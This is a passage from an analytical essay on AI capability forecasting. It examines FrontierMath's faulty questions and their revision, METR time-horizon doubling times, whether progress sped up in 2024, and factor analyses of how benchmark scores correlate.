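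Rescaling a benchmark's scores without changing their order doesn't affect whether an outcome was above or below the forecast, or its percentile in the forecaster's distribution. It doesn't change the calendar error either, because the day on which a model passed a given score stays the same. The MATH score that Hypermind's forecasters expected in June 2025 came three years early on any such scale.

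Comparisons of the size of forecast errors are less reliable. Todd's error on FrontierMath is larger in log-odds than the 2022 error on MATH, but this comparison is meaningful only if both tests follow the logistic curve. Claims that progress has sped up, including the one about 2024, depend even more on equal units because they compare progress in one interval with progress in another.

### What can go wrong with a score

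Rescaling is harmless to a calendar error, but a change in the test is not, and neither is a score that misrepresents the model.

Designers usually choose tasks that the leading models mostly fail, because a test the models already pass is of little use, so scores on a new benchmark tend to start near the floor. With FrontierMath close to saturation, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used 68 of 652 open problems, selected for mathematical interest and difficulty, and gave each of five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). That score reflects the selection as much as the model, and it would probably have been higher on an easier 68 from the same list.

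People who write forecasting questions favour these new tests because scores on the old ones have little room left to rise. The record therefore includes many benchmarks whose scores were about to climb from near zero, the stage at which steady progress looks most like a surge. Some of the early arrivals may reflect which tests people asked about.

All-or-nothing scoring makes the surge steeper. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many abilities seemed to "emerge" suddenly in language models because of how they were scored. When they gave credit for partly correct answers, many jumps turned into gradual gains. Our World in Data notes that FrontierMath gives one point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise.

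This makes scores hard to forecast, but it does not fully explain the error in the first MATH forecast. If a MATH problem takes ten steps and all of them must be right, the starting score of 6.9% implies about 77% reliability per step, the forecast of 12.7% about 81%, and the result of 50.3% about 93%. The forecast therefore implied that the error rate per step would fall by a fifth, but it fell by more than 70%.

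Scores also depend on how much compute a model may use and on the software around it. On the first version of FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest problems, GPT-5.2 scored 17% at its highest ordinary setting, while the more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. Google's "AI co-mathematician" scored 48% on the same problems, but Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) notes that it ran without the compute limits applied to other models.

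*AI forecasting in 2026* describes a tournament for forecasting bots in which the five best bots with elaborate software beat their plain baseline by 5 to 11 points per question. New models were adding about 0.9 points a month, so good software raised scores by about as much as nine months of new models. Forecasting bots are a special case, but the same comparison would be useful for any benchmark.

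Scores also depend on who runs the test. The AI Digest survey used 80.9% as the best SWE-bench Verified score of 2025. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* reports 77%, from Epoch AI's own runs, for the best of the leading late-2025 models it compares. Using that score would have increased the forecast error from 7 points to 11. Developers may also test a version of a model that the public cannot use. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* attributes one early gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch AI's mostly to OpenAI having used its best internal version.

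Some results are missing or incomplete. The forecast for RE-Bench was 1.1, almost exactly the outcome of 1.13. But that outcome came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if tested. The score also leaves out two of the seven tasks. The tasks have different maximum scores, from 1.25 to 2.53, so the highest possible average could be anywhere from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two are missing. The forecast's accuracy is less impressive because testing other models or including all seven tasks could easily have changed the outcome.

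OSWorld changed while the forecasts were open. Its organisers replaced or altered most of the tasks in July 2025 and have since edited the instructions for another 10%. About a tenth of the tasks also rely on live web pages. The 12.6-point miss is therefore the difference between a forecast for one set of tasks and a result on a largely different set, and nobody knows which set was easier.

Leaked questions push scores up. This is a risk for FrontierMath because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and can see most of it. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in the three easier tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions.

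If OpenAI's models had learned those solutions, they should do better on those problems than on the ones whose solutions Epoch AI held back. In the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the first group and 55% of the second. Neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 Pro had shown the same pattern in Tier 4, with 18% and 50%, and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* concludes that there was no evidence of over-fitting. A modest leak in the easier tiers remains possible, since the models would also do better on the problems OpenAI had solutions for if some had leaked.

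### The FrontierMath revision

Faulty questions affected FrontierMath scores far more than any visible leak did. Early checks had suggested that about one problem in 20 needed correcting. On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the final figure was 42%. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a corrected second version on 12 June, on which models ranked much as before but all scored higher.

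The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* allows a rough estimate of the effect. Of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, which most of the forecasts concern, Epoch AI corrected 123 and removed 5, so about 57% had been sound. Suppose that each faulty problem cost a model the point even when its mathematics was right. Then:

first-version score ≈ share of sound problems × second-version score

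GPT-5.2 scores 67% on the second version. The formula gives a score of 38% on the first version, where OpenAI had reported 40.3%. In Tier 4, where 62% of the first version's problems were sound, GPT-5.2 scores 32% on the second version. The formula gives 20% on the first version, and the actual score was 17%.

This explanation works less well for the later GPT-5.5, whose Tier 4 score rose from about 35% to 72.5%, according to Digital Applied. The faults alone would produce a smaller rise. Tier 4 has so few problems that chance could account for some of the increase, and the two runs may have used different settings.

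The figures in the forecasting record come from both versions:

| Figure | Role | FrontierMath version |
|---|---|---|
| About 25% (OpenAI) or 18.7% (Epoch AI) for o3 | Starting score | First |
| 40% for the end of 2025, AI Digest | Forecast | First |
| 40.7% at the end of 2025 | Outcome | First |
| 32% for the end of 2026, Todd | Forecast | First |
| 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro, before the revision | Later score | First |
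| 87% for Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Later score | Second |
| 94% in September 2026 | Outcome so far | Second |

The AI Digest forecast and its outcome both belong to the first version, so the comparison is fair. But the revision casts doubt on one lesson people drew from that outcome. Epoch AI's review treats its author's forecast of well over 50%, based on the problems' difficulty levels, as a mistake. Yet a model from December 2025 scores 67% on the corrected problems, so the forecast may have missed because of wrong answers in the test rather than bad reasoning about difficulty.

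Other forecasters mistook the test's limit for the models' limit. On Manifold, a website where people bet play money on forecasts, several automated traders on the question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* argued that all models together had solved only 57% of the problems and that current methods would stall at about 70%. But 57% is also the share of problems in Tiers 1 to 3 that are sound. The match is partly coincidence, since models presumably missed some sound problems and got credit on some faulty ones, but the faulty problems probably explain most of the apparent limit.

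The market's creator had said that only the original FrontierMath would count, when other traders were assuming that 5% to 10% of its problems had errors. Since 43% were faulty, the market's result depends on whether the second version still counts as the original benchmark.

Todd predicted 32% for the end of 2026 on the first version of the test, but the 94% is a score on the second version. Converting his 32% to the second version, with either the formula or GPT-5.2's two scores, gives 53% to 56%. This shrinks the miss from 62 points to about 40, and from 3.5 to about 2.5 in log-odds. The correction of the test therefore accounts for about a third of the miss in points and more than a quarter in log-odds.

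The conversion assumes that Todd was extending the first version's uncorrected scores. That cannot be quite right, because he also forecast 97% for 2030, a score that may have been impossible on that version. *Introducing LEAP* reported in 2025 that 23% of experts and 6% of the public expected AI to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. This forecast has the same problem, because on the faulty version the sceptics might have been right whatever the models could do.

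The next survey will have the same difficulty. AI Futures Project closed its forecasts for 2026 on 25 January, more than four months before the revision. One question asks for the best Tier 4 score. According to a matching Manifold market, *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, the question resolves on an updated version of the test if Epoch AI releases one of comparable difficulty. In May, traders thought 60% to 70% was the most likely range and gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more. Epoch AI now lists a best score of 100%. A perfect system would have scored about 62% on the first version, by the formula above, so the traders may have been nearly right about that version.

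### A thin public record

Few other benchmarks offer the same model's scores before and after a correction, so it is usually much harder to tell how a change of test has affected scores. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones from public data and ended up auditing that data. The audit covers 62 AI systems, with evidence up to 12 August 2026.

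Only seven of the 62 systems have both an estimate of training compute and a METR 50% time horizon. All 35 open-weight systems (those whose developers publish the trained model) have a compute estimate, but none has a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 have a horizon, but 19 have no compute estimate, including all those released in 2026. Anyone predicting horizons from compute therefore has to fit a line through seven points, none from 2026. The gaps depend on what companies choose to disclose, so they are not random.

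Costa also counted 71 quantitative results, of which 52 (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. Errors in METR's tasks or methods would affect all 52. When sources are weighted by how many results they contributed, the record is equivalent to one with fewer than two equally represented sources.

Costa chose the systems partly for an analysis of compute and capability, and warns that the sample is not a census. The 73% in particular is weak evidence about AI evaluation as a whole. It also seems to count METR's 50% and 80% horizons separately, since 26 models with two horizons each make exactly 52 results. If each model were counted once, METR's share would be about 58%.

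In the audit's other test, Costa examined how replacing a benchmark with a new version affects the measured pace. METR had measured seven of the systems on both the first version of its time-horizon tasks and the revised version 1.1. Costa compared the two sets of results on a logarithmic scale and found a slope of 1.21 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), so each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. If horizons had doubled every seven months on the old tasks, they would double every 5.8 months on the new tasks for the same models. A forecaster who extended the old series and was scored on the new one would appear to have underestimated progress.

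Seven systems are too few to establish the size of this effect. Costa calculates that detecting a slope 10% away from 1 would take about 31 systems if the data were equally noisy.

A comparison of MMLU with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, gives Lewis's argument a concrete form. Across six systems, Costa finds a slope of 0.98 in log-odds, which would mean that the new test simply shifts every model down by a similar amount. In plain percentages the slope is 1.31, so that gaps between models look almost a third wider on the new test. The scores are the same in both calculations. (MMLU-Pro also has different questions and more answer options, so it was never a pure revision.)

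### Misses that measurement cannot explain

None of these objections apply to the forecasts about famous open problems in mathematics. Those forecasts concerned whether AI would solve such a problem and involved no scale or test set, so benchmark flaws cannot explain the gap between the predicted date of 2054 and the actual date of 2026.

The error in the revenue forecast is measured in dollars, which Lewis considers one of the least bad units available. The error in the first MATH forecast is too large for distorted measurement alone to explain. Forecasters predicted the score on a fixed set of problems ten months ahead, and the actual score was four times what they predicted.

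Even on FrontierMath, most of the forecast error is real. The best score on the faulty first version was 40.7% in December 2025, so models had passed the 32% Todd forecast at least a year early, before the June revision corrected any problems. GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 50% on the same version. The faulty answers had made progress during those months look smaller than it was.

Measurement error could explain most of the gap in several of the smaller misses. If 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are faulty, a score of 80.9% means that the best system solved 85% to 90% of the sound ones, which is about what the median respondent predicted for the whole test. But some respondents had already allowed for a ceiling near 90%, so faulty tasks do not fully explain the miss. Low estimates of the share of faulty tasks in other benchmarks may also be too low, since the figure for FrontierMath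 rose from an estimated 5% to 42%.

Recent misses in time-horizon forecasts are harder to judge. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a mid-January forecast for the whole year already looked clearly too low by early March. There is little doubt that the forecast was too low, but the size of the miss is uncertain because the newest models are near the top of the range METR can measure, where a few tasks can move the estimate by hours.

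Luck may explain part of the jump to 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro, but it is unlikely to explain the 53% that Todd reports for the end of 2025. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average has about a one-in-20 chance of solving at least five out of 15, and a lucky result is more likely because the question uses the best score from many models.

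## Whether progress sped up in 2024

Two long-running measures, Epoch AI's capability index and METR's time horizons, show AI progress speeding up in 2024. Whether the speedup was real affects which of the three explanations best fits the forecast errors.

### The bend in the capability index

The finding that growth in Epoch AI's index nearly doubled from April 2024 rests on a method from Ho and colleagues, who fitted a line with one bend to the capabilities of the leading models and let the data choose the date of the bend. Before it, the best models gained 0.352 units a year. Afterwards they gained 0.689, which is 1.95 times as fast. (The step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is about 0.55 units on this scale, and so is the average yearly gain over the whole period.)

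Ho and colleagues had set a threshold of 2 for counting a change as an acceleration, so this change narrowly falls short. On simulated data with no acceleration, their test still reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if the test never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would raise the probability of one from 50% to only about 72%.

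Ho and colleagues also extended the trend as it stood in September 2024 and compared it with the following year's models. The forecast was slightly too low. They had deliberately chosen the date when a forecast from past data would do worst, and all the models that set records after it were reasoning models.

A small shortfall on the index can mean a large one in time horizon. By their estimate, a model with capability C has a time horizon of roughly exp(3.69C − 4.58) minutes. If a forecast extends the slower line for a year while progress follows the faster one, it ends up 0.34 units too low and underestimates the time horizon by a factor of about 3.5. By the same formula, the horizon doubles every 6.4 months on the slower line and every 3.3 months on the faster one.

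The April 2024 date for the bend is a little awkward, because reasoning models appeared several months later. This may be because reasoning models raised scores suddenly, and a line that can bend but not jump has to start rising early to meet the higher scores.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which allows for a jump, compares eight curves on four measures: the capability index, METR's horizons, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, the test of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, scored its predictions over the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. On the first three measures, two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

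On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup developers have not concentrated on in training. The WeirdML data also covers only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily miss a change.

The three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. They also overlap, since FrontierMath scores feed both the mathematics index and the capability index. Three positive results out of four are good evidence that progress sped up on checkable problems, but much weaker evidence that it sped up in general. Several other accelerating curves predicted about as well as the two lines, so the analysis doesn't establish a rate of progress.

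### How METR gets a doubling time

METR's first set of tasks included 66 single steps of software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, 97 tasks that take between a minute and about 30 hours, and the seven RE-Bench problems, which count as eight hours each. For most tasks, METR measured length as the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded. Each model tried each task about eight times.

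The S-curve that METR fits to a model's results gives its horizon at any success rate p, not just 50%. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the formula is:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. At 80% the bracket equals 1/4, so a model with a slope of 1 has an 80% horizon a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a slope of almost exactly 1, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Until March 2026, METR mistakenly included a penalty in the fit, which kept it from finding the best-fitting values of h and β.

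A model with a two-hour horizon solves about half of two-hour tasks, but its chance of success can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a task therefore adds little information, and the precision of a horizon estimate depends mostly on the number of different tasks close to that length.

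To estimate the trend, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249, for 2019 to early 2025. METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the method does not build in exponential growth.

The early part of that line is less reliable than the late part. Models from before 2023 failed every task longer than a minute, and METR wrote the 66 very short tasks partly so that it could measure those models. Success rates jump between the short tasks and the longer ones, so comparing the pace before and after 2023 also means comparing two kinds of task.

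### From seven months to four

People often quote METR's doubling time as having fallen from seven months to four. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) even gives four months as the finding of the original graph. The two figures cover different periods. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks in January, allows a comparison by starting year:

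| Models included | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, with the original estimates for the earliest models |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The seven-month figure comes from the top row, rounded up, and the four-month figure comes from the middle row of the last column. The doubling time for the full period hasn't changed.

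If the pace were constant, every row would show about the same number. The numbers fall in both columns, which points to a speed-up. On the original tasks, however, the intervals for the first two rows overlap widely. On the revised tasks, the interval from 2023 ends at 161 days, just below the lower end of the original whole-period interval. METR gives no intervals for the models from 2024.

GPT-4 shows how much the choice of tasks matters. Between its March and November 2023 versions, the horizon METR measured rose from 5.4 to 8.5 minutes on the original tasks, but only from 3.5 to 3.6 minutes on the revised tasks. The revised tasks therefore show almost no progress for most of 2023 and a steeper climb afterwards, and a trend that starts in 2024 leaves out the flat part. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Costa found the same stretching of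 the scale when comparing the two sets of tasks.

### A year of doubling, and Cotra's forecast

If a horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. When 2026 began, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. From there, the rates give very different results:

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|
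| 7 months | 3.3× | about 16 hours |
| 4 months | 8× | 40 hours |
| 3.6 months (109 days) | 10× | about 50 hours |
| 2.9 months (89 days) | 17× | about 86 hours |

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reviews her 14 January forecast for the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile about 15 and her 80th about 40. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but she set her median higher because the more recent pace might have been faster.

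Her median implies a doubling every 5.3 months, almost exactly the trend since 2023 on METR's original tasks. Her 80th percentile implies a doubling every four months, so she gave about a one-in-five chance to progress at least that fast. Two weeks later, results on METR's revised tasks suggested about that pace.

In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR put its horizon at about 12 hours. Even if horizons had immediately gone back to doubling every seven months, they would have reached about 32 hours by the end of December, so the median looked too low after less than two months.

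The 12-hour estimate has a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end is barely above Opus 4.5's five hours, and the high end is fifteen months of progress beyond Opus 4.5 if horizons double every four months. But the errors in the two models' estimates are correlated because both models were tested on the same tasks. If those tasks were unusually easy for AI, both horizons are too high. The growth from one model to the next is therefore less uncertain than either interval alone suggests.

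Cotra gave more weight to the number of long tasks Opus 4.6 could solve. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's set with estimated lengths of more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. She raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours, but doubted that her colleagues at METR could write tasks long enough to check it. METR's warning about estimates above 16 hours also applies to her first forecast, because most of its probability was above that limit.

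METR has since tried to raise the limit. Its 20 November update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

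### Uncertain task lengths

The evidence is weakest for the long tasks. In the January version, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. Many of the shorter tasks also lack a usable measured time, and 29% of all tasks rely on an expert's estimate instead.

Errors in METR's estimates of task length don't necessarily distort the trend. If every task took twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. The trend could be wrong if the percentage error grows or shrinks with task length.

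In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. For a four-month doubling time, that is at most about 12 days either way, far too little to raise it to seven months.

The horizons themselves changed much more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's completion times would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, equal to about five months of progress if horizons double every four months. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, because successful completion times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that many people fail.

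METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested. If it did, the recorded times would underestimate how long an ordinary professional needs, so the horizons of recent models would be too low and the true doubling time would be shorter than four months. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

A reliable average rate of progress does not show whether or when the rate changed. According to *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, four reasonable curves fit METR's revised data equally well and give similar estimates for the past but very different forecasts. Epoch AI had the same difficulty choosing among accelerating curves.

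### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and required only that difficulty never fall as human time increases. In their analysis of 26 models on 228 tasks, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

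This could have made progress appear to speed up around 2024 even if it hadn't. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023, and OpenAI's o1 had one of 39 minutes at the end of 2024, so the leading models crossed the flat stretch during those two years. They would have needed only a modest gain in ability to do so.

METR's published trend seems to have avoided the problem by accident. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons were. Because METR fits a straight line through the flat stretch, its graph effectively plots ability on an axis labeled in minutes. The flat stretch is a good reason to distrust the minutes, especially for models from 2023 and 2024, but it does not account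 for the bend. Nguyen and Fithian also don't dispute the exponential growth.

### One artefact in two series

The capability index and the time horizons show quite similar speed-ups. Ho and colleagues compare their 1.95-fold speed-up in the index with the 1.75-fold speed-up that a fall in the time horizons' doubling time from seven months to four would imply. But Lewis's objection that AI measures have not been shown to have equal units applies to both series, and the results may be similar because both measures have the same flaw.

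Both series use a logistic curve to turn successes and failures into a scale, and both rely heavily on programming and other checkable tasks. If the tasks within reach of the 2022 models varied widely in true difficulty, while those within reach of the 2024 models were bunched together, models improving at a constant rate would have passed more tasks per month in 2024. Both series would then have turned upwards at about the same time, so comparing them can't rule out this explanation.

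WeirdML is slight evidence against the simplest version of this objection, that the logistic curve produces an acceleration by itself. Epoch AI put WeirdML scores on a logistic scale too, and they show no acceleration. An uneven spread of tasks could still produce one.

Very long tasks may also distort the horizon. Cotra points out that a month-long software project is largely a collection of shorter jobs, which a team can divide up. If agents that can handle 80-hour jobs could also plan the division and keep good records, they might make progress on projects of any size, and their horizon would rise sharply without a comparable gain in ability. She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project precisely enough might take two months. This effect could not have caused the change in 2024, when the best horizons were still under an hour, but it is a reason for caution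 about any sharp rise from here.

If the apparent speed-up were a measurement artefact, that would matter less to forecasters than to people trying to explain the forecasts. Anyone who predicted METR's horizon for the end of 2025 was predicting METR's measurement, so a bend in that series would have made the forecast wrong whether or not progress in AI ability had sped up.

### What forecasters could have known

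In early 2025, the evidence could support either the long-run pace or a faster one. In March, Kwa and colleagues reported a doubling time of 104 days for models from 2024 on, about half the long-run figure, and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. But the 104-day trend rested on six models, and the researchers wrote that its difference from the long-run trend was hard to distinguish from noise. They also suspected that the SWE-bench figure was too short because the benchmark's annotators had underestimated how long the easiest tasks take.

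They thought the growth rate was more likely to rise than fall as developers trained models to carry out long series of actions, but allowed that the gains of 2024 might be a one-time boost. Extrapolating the long-run trend put a horizon of one working month around late 2029, while extrapolating the newer trend gave an even chance of reaching it in 2027 or early 2028.

The 2025 result fell between the two trends. Starting from o1's 39 minutes, a year of doubling every 212 days gives about 2.1 hours, and a year of doubling every 104 days gives about 7.4 hours. On the same set of tasks, METR measured 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. This implies a doubling about every four months, close to the 135 days that Greenblatt at Redwood Research had calculated in August. METR's interval for Opus 4.5, from 1.8 to 21 hours, includes both predictions.

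Respondents to the AI Digest survey had less evidence, because they answered before METR published its paper. A formal test would not have helped them much. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method detects a doubling of the pace within two or three months if all models speed up, so it could in principle have given a warning in mid-2024. But Ho and colleagues did not publish it until late 2025, and because it gives so many false alarms, a warning would have been a better reason to widen the forecast range than to raise the median.

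The change of pace is a fair defence of forecasts made at the start of 2025, but a much weaker one of forecasts made in 2026. In the LEAP survey that opened in April 2026, the median expert forecast that the 80% horizon would rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December, which implies a doubling about every seven months. METR had published the 131-day figure almost three months earlier, and in its original paper it had found nearly the same doubling time for 80% horizons as for 50% ones. Most of the panel did not follow this newer trend, which would have given about 5.8 hours, close to Todd's forecast of 6.

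### What would settle the matter

Progress on mathematics and programming probably did speed up in 2024, since the change appears on several measures and holds under different assumptions about how long tasks take humans. It is less clear whether the change is permanent. If reasoning models brought only a one-time jump, their time horizons should return to doubling about every seven months. Results up to early 2026 don't seem to show that, but the newest models are too close to the limit of what METR can measure to estimate the growth rate precisely.

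Better measurements of the earlier pace would help as much as measurements of new models. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the revised tasks, and none from before 2023, partly because some are no longer available. Running the older models that are still available on the same set of tasks as the newer ones, with enough tasks of every length, would keep changes in the test from affecting the comparison. METR could also time people on more of the long tasks and publish how skilled those people were.

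To test whether progress sped up more generally, Epoch AI is looking for benchmarks outside mathematics and programming that cover a wide enough range of models to show a trend from before 2024. WeirdML has only one year of data from before then, which shows how hard it is to build such a record after starting late.

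## Whether benchmarks rise together or at different speeds

The speed-up of 2024 is clearest in mathematics and programming, and it is unclear whether other kinds of benchmark will follow. If a single ability drives all scores, a late benchmark is just harder than the others and will rise once models are good enough. If there are several abilities, a late benchmark may depend on one that improves slowly, and could stay behind for years.

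On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, the best models have gained about 0.69 units of capability a year since April 2024. If this one measure of capability determines every benchmark score through the S-curve equation, then at that rate the best models will reach 50% on a benchmark about two years later than on one that is 1.4 units easier.

Suppose coding ability grows by 0.7 units a year and image ability by 0.35. If they start out equal, image ability takes two years to reach the level coding ability reached in one, and eight years to reach the level coding ability reached in four. The delay grows from one year to four, so a forecaster who assumed a constant delay would keep expecting image scores to rise sooner than they do.

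Under both views, a late benchmark can eventually reach a high score, and the views differ only on when. A benchmark catching up is therefore weaker evidence for a single ability than it may seem.

### How factor analysis works

Researchers usually study this question with factor analysis, which psychologists developed to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The researchers start with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They measure how strongly the scores on each pair of benchmarks are correlated, then look for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could produce those correlations.

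A benchmark's loading on a factor measures how closely its scores follow that factor. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. If two coding benchmarks with those loadings correlate at 0.9 instead, they share something that the other benchmarks lack. Enough excess correlation of this kind justifies adding a second factor.

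Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied the method to scores that Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026. Artificial Analysis runs every model through the same tests. The data cover 421 configurations, each a single model at one setting for how long it reasons. The twelve benchmarks include graduate-level science questions, research physics, coding, instruction following and tasks from paid professional work. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve.

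All the benchmarks were positively correlated. The mean rank correlation was 0.79, where 1 would mean that every benchmark ranked the models in the same order. Zhu extracted three factors, and the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share. That percentage is the first factor's share of the total squared loadings, which were 7.79 for the first factor, 2.34 for the second and 0.32 for the third.

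Zhu decided how many factors to keep by comparing the strength of each with what a same-sized table of random numbers would produce. The first factor had a strength of 9.53, while random data rarely exceed 1.79. The second had a strength of 0.91, below the 1.57 that random data can produce, so by this rule there is only one factor.

The number of factors depends on the rule used to choose it. A common statistical criterion would have kept four in the same data. Among the earlier studies that Zhu reviews, Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 29 language models on 27 tasks, while Maimon and colleagues, using a more permissive rule, found eight in 60 models on 44 benchmarks. The studies agree much more closely that scores rise and fall together. Ilić and Gignac found a mean correlation of 0.73 among twelve tests across 591 models.

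A similar pattern appears within METR's own tasks. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, the host Daniel Filan points out that models from GPT-4 onwards tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks as one another, much more than earlier models did. Rein, a METR researcher, was not sure why. METR had to test the oldest models differently, which might account for it.

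### How much of the factor is release date

Height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age. The correlation is much weaker among ten-year-olds alone. AI benchmarks could be correlated for the same reason, since newer models do better on nearly all of them.

Release date accounts for about half of the variation in Zhu's first factor. When Zhu removed the trend over time from every benchmark and repeated the analysis, the first factor's share of the variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 14.9-point drop just missed the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance. Its 95% interval runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point drop, so it remains very uncertain how much of the factor is a shared trend. With only one configuration per model, the share started at 90.2% and fell by 24.1 points.

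Kearns ran a similar analysis on an older leaderboard of openly available models, removing the effect of model size instead of release date. The mean correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Much of the correlation remains when either effect is removed, probably because models of the same age or size still differ in overall quality.

With the time trend removed, Zhu's three factors correspond roughly to practical tasks, academic knowledge, and difficult physics. GDPval, a benchmark of paid professional work, loads at 0.84 on the practical factor. GPQA loads at 0.95 on the knowledge factor, and CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, loads at 0.99 on the physics factor. The physics factor correlates at about 0.7 with each of the other two, so the three are far from separate abilities. The factors are also tentative, because the comparison with random data supported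 only one.

### Predicting one benchmark from the others

Zhu also tested how well the factors predict scores by hiding the scores on one benchmark and estimating them from the other eleven. The main targets were GDPval and three other benchmarks of practical work. A model's simple average on the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Three factors explained 81%, and their typical error was about 9% lower.

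The three factors improved predictions for the practical benchmarks by a small amount that is unlikely to be due to chance. They reduced squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where always guessing the average score gives an error of about 1. They also improved predictions for seven of the other eight benchmarks, so the gain is not limited to the practical ones.

The result depends on the statistical method. Three factors did better than the plain average with the two methods that fit straight-line relationships, but worse with the two based on decision trees, which repeatedly split the models into groups. The tree methods made larger errors overall on the practical benchmarks, which is a reason to give them less weight.

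Some of the gain may come from near-duplicates. The twelve benchmarks include two versions of Terminal-Bench, where models type commands into a computer, and two benchmarks from another family that tests tool use. When Zhu hid one of a pair, the other was still a predictor, and a set of factors can give it more weight than a plain average can. Zhu notes that hiding all four practical benchmarks at once would have been a stricter test.

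For a forecaster, the difference between one factor and three is modest here. An overall index gives most of the information about how a model will do on an untried benchmark of the same general kind. But the test used models from the same period for both fitting and prediction, while forecasters have to predict the scores of models that don't exist yet.

### One factor can hide different speeds

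Even with these correlations, benchmarks can rise at different speeds. Suppose every model's score on an image test is half its score on a coding test. The two scores are perfectly correlated, and one factor explains both. But the image score rises half as fast, and when the best model scores 90% on coding, it scores 45% on images.

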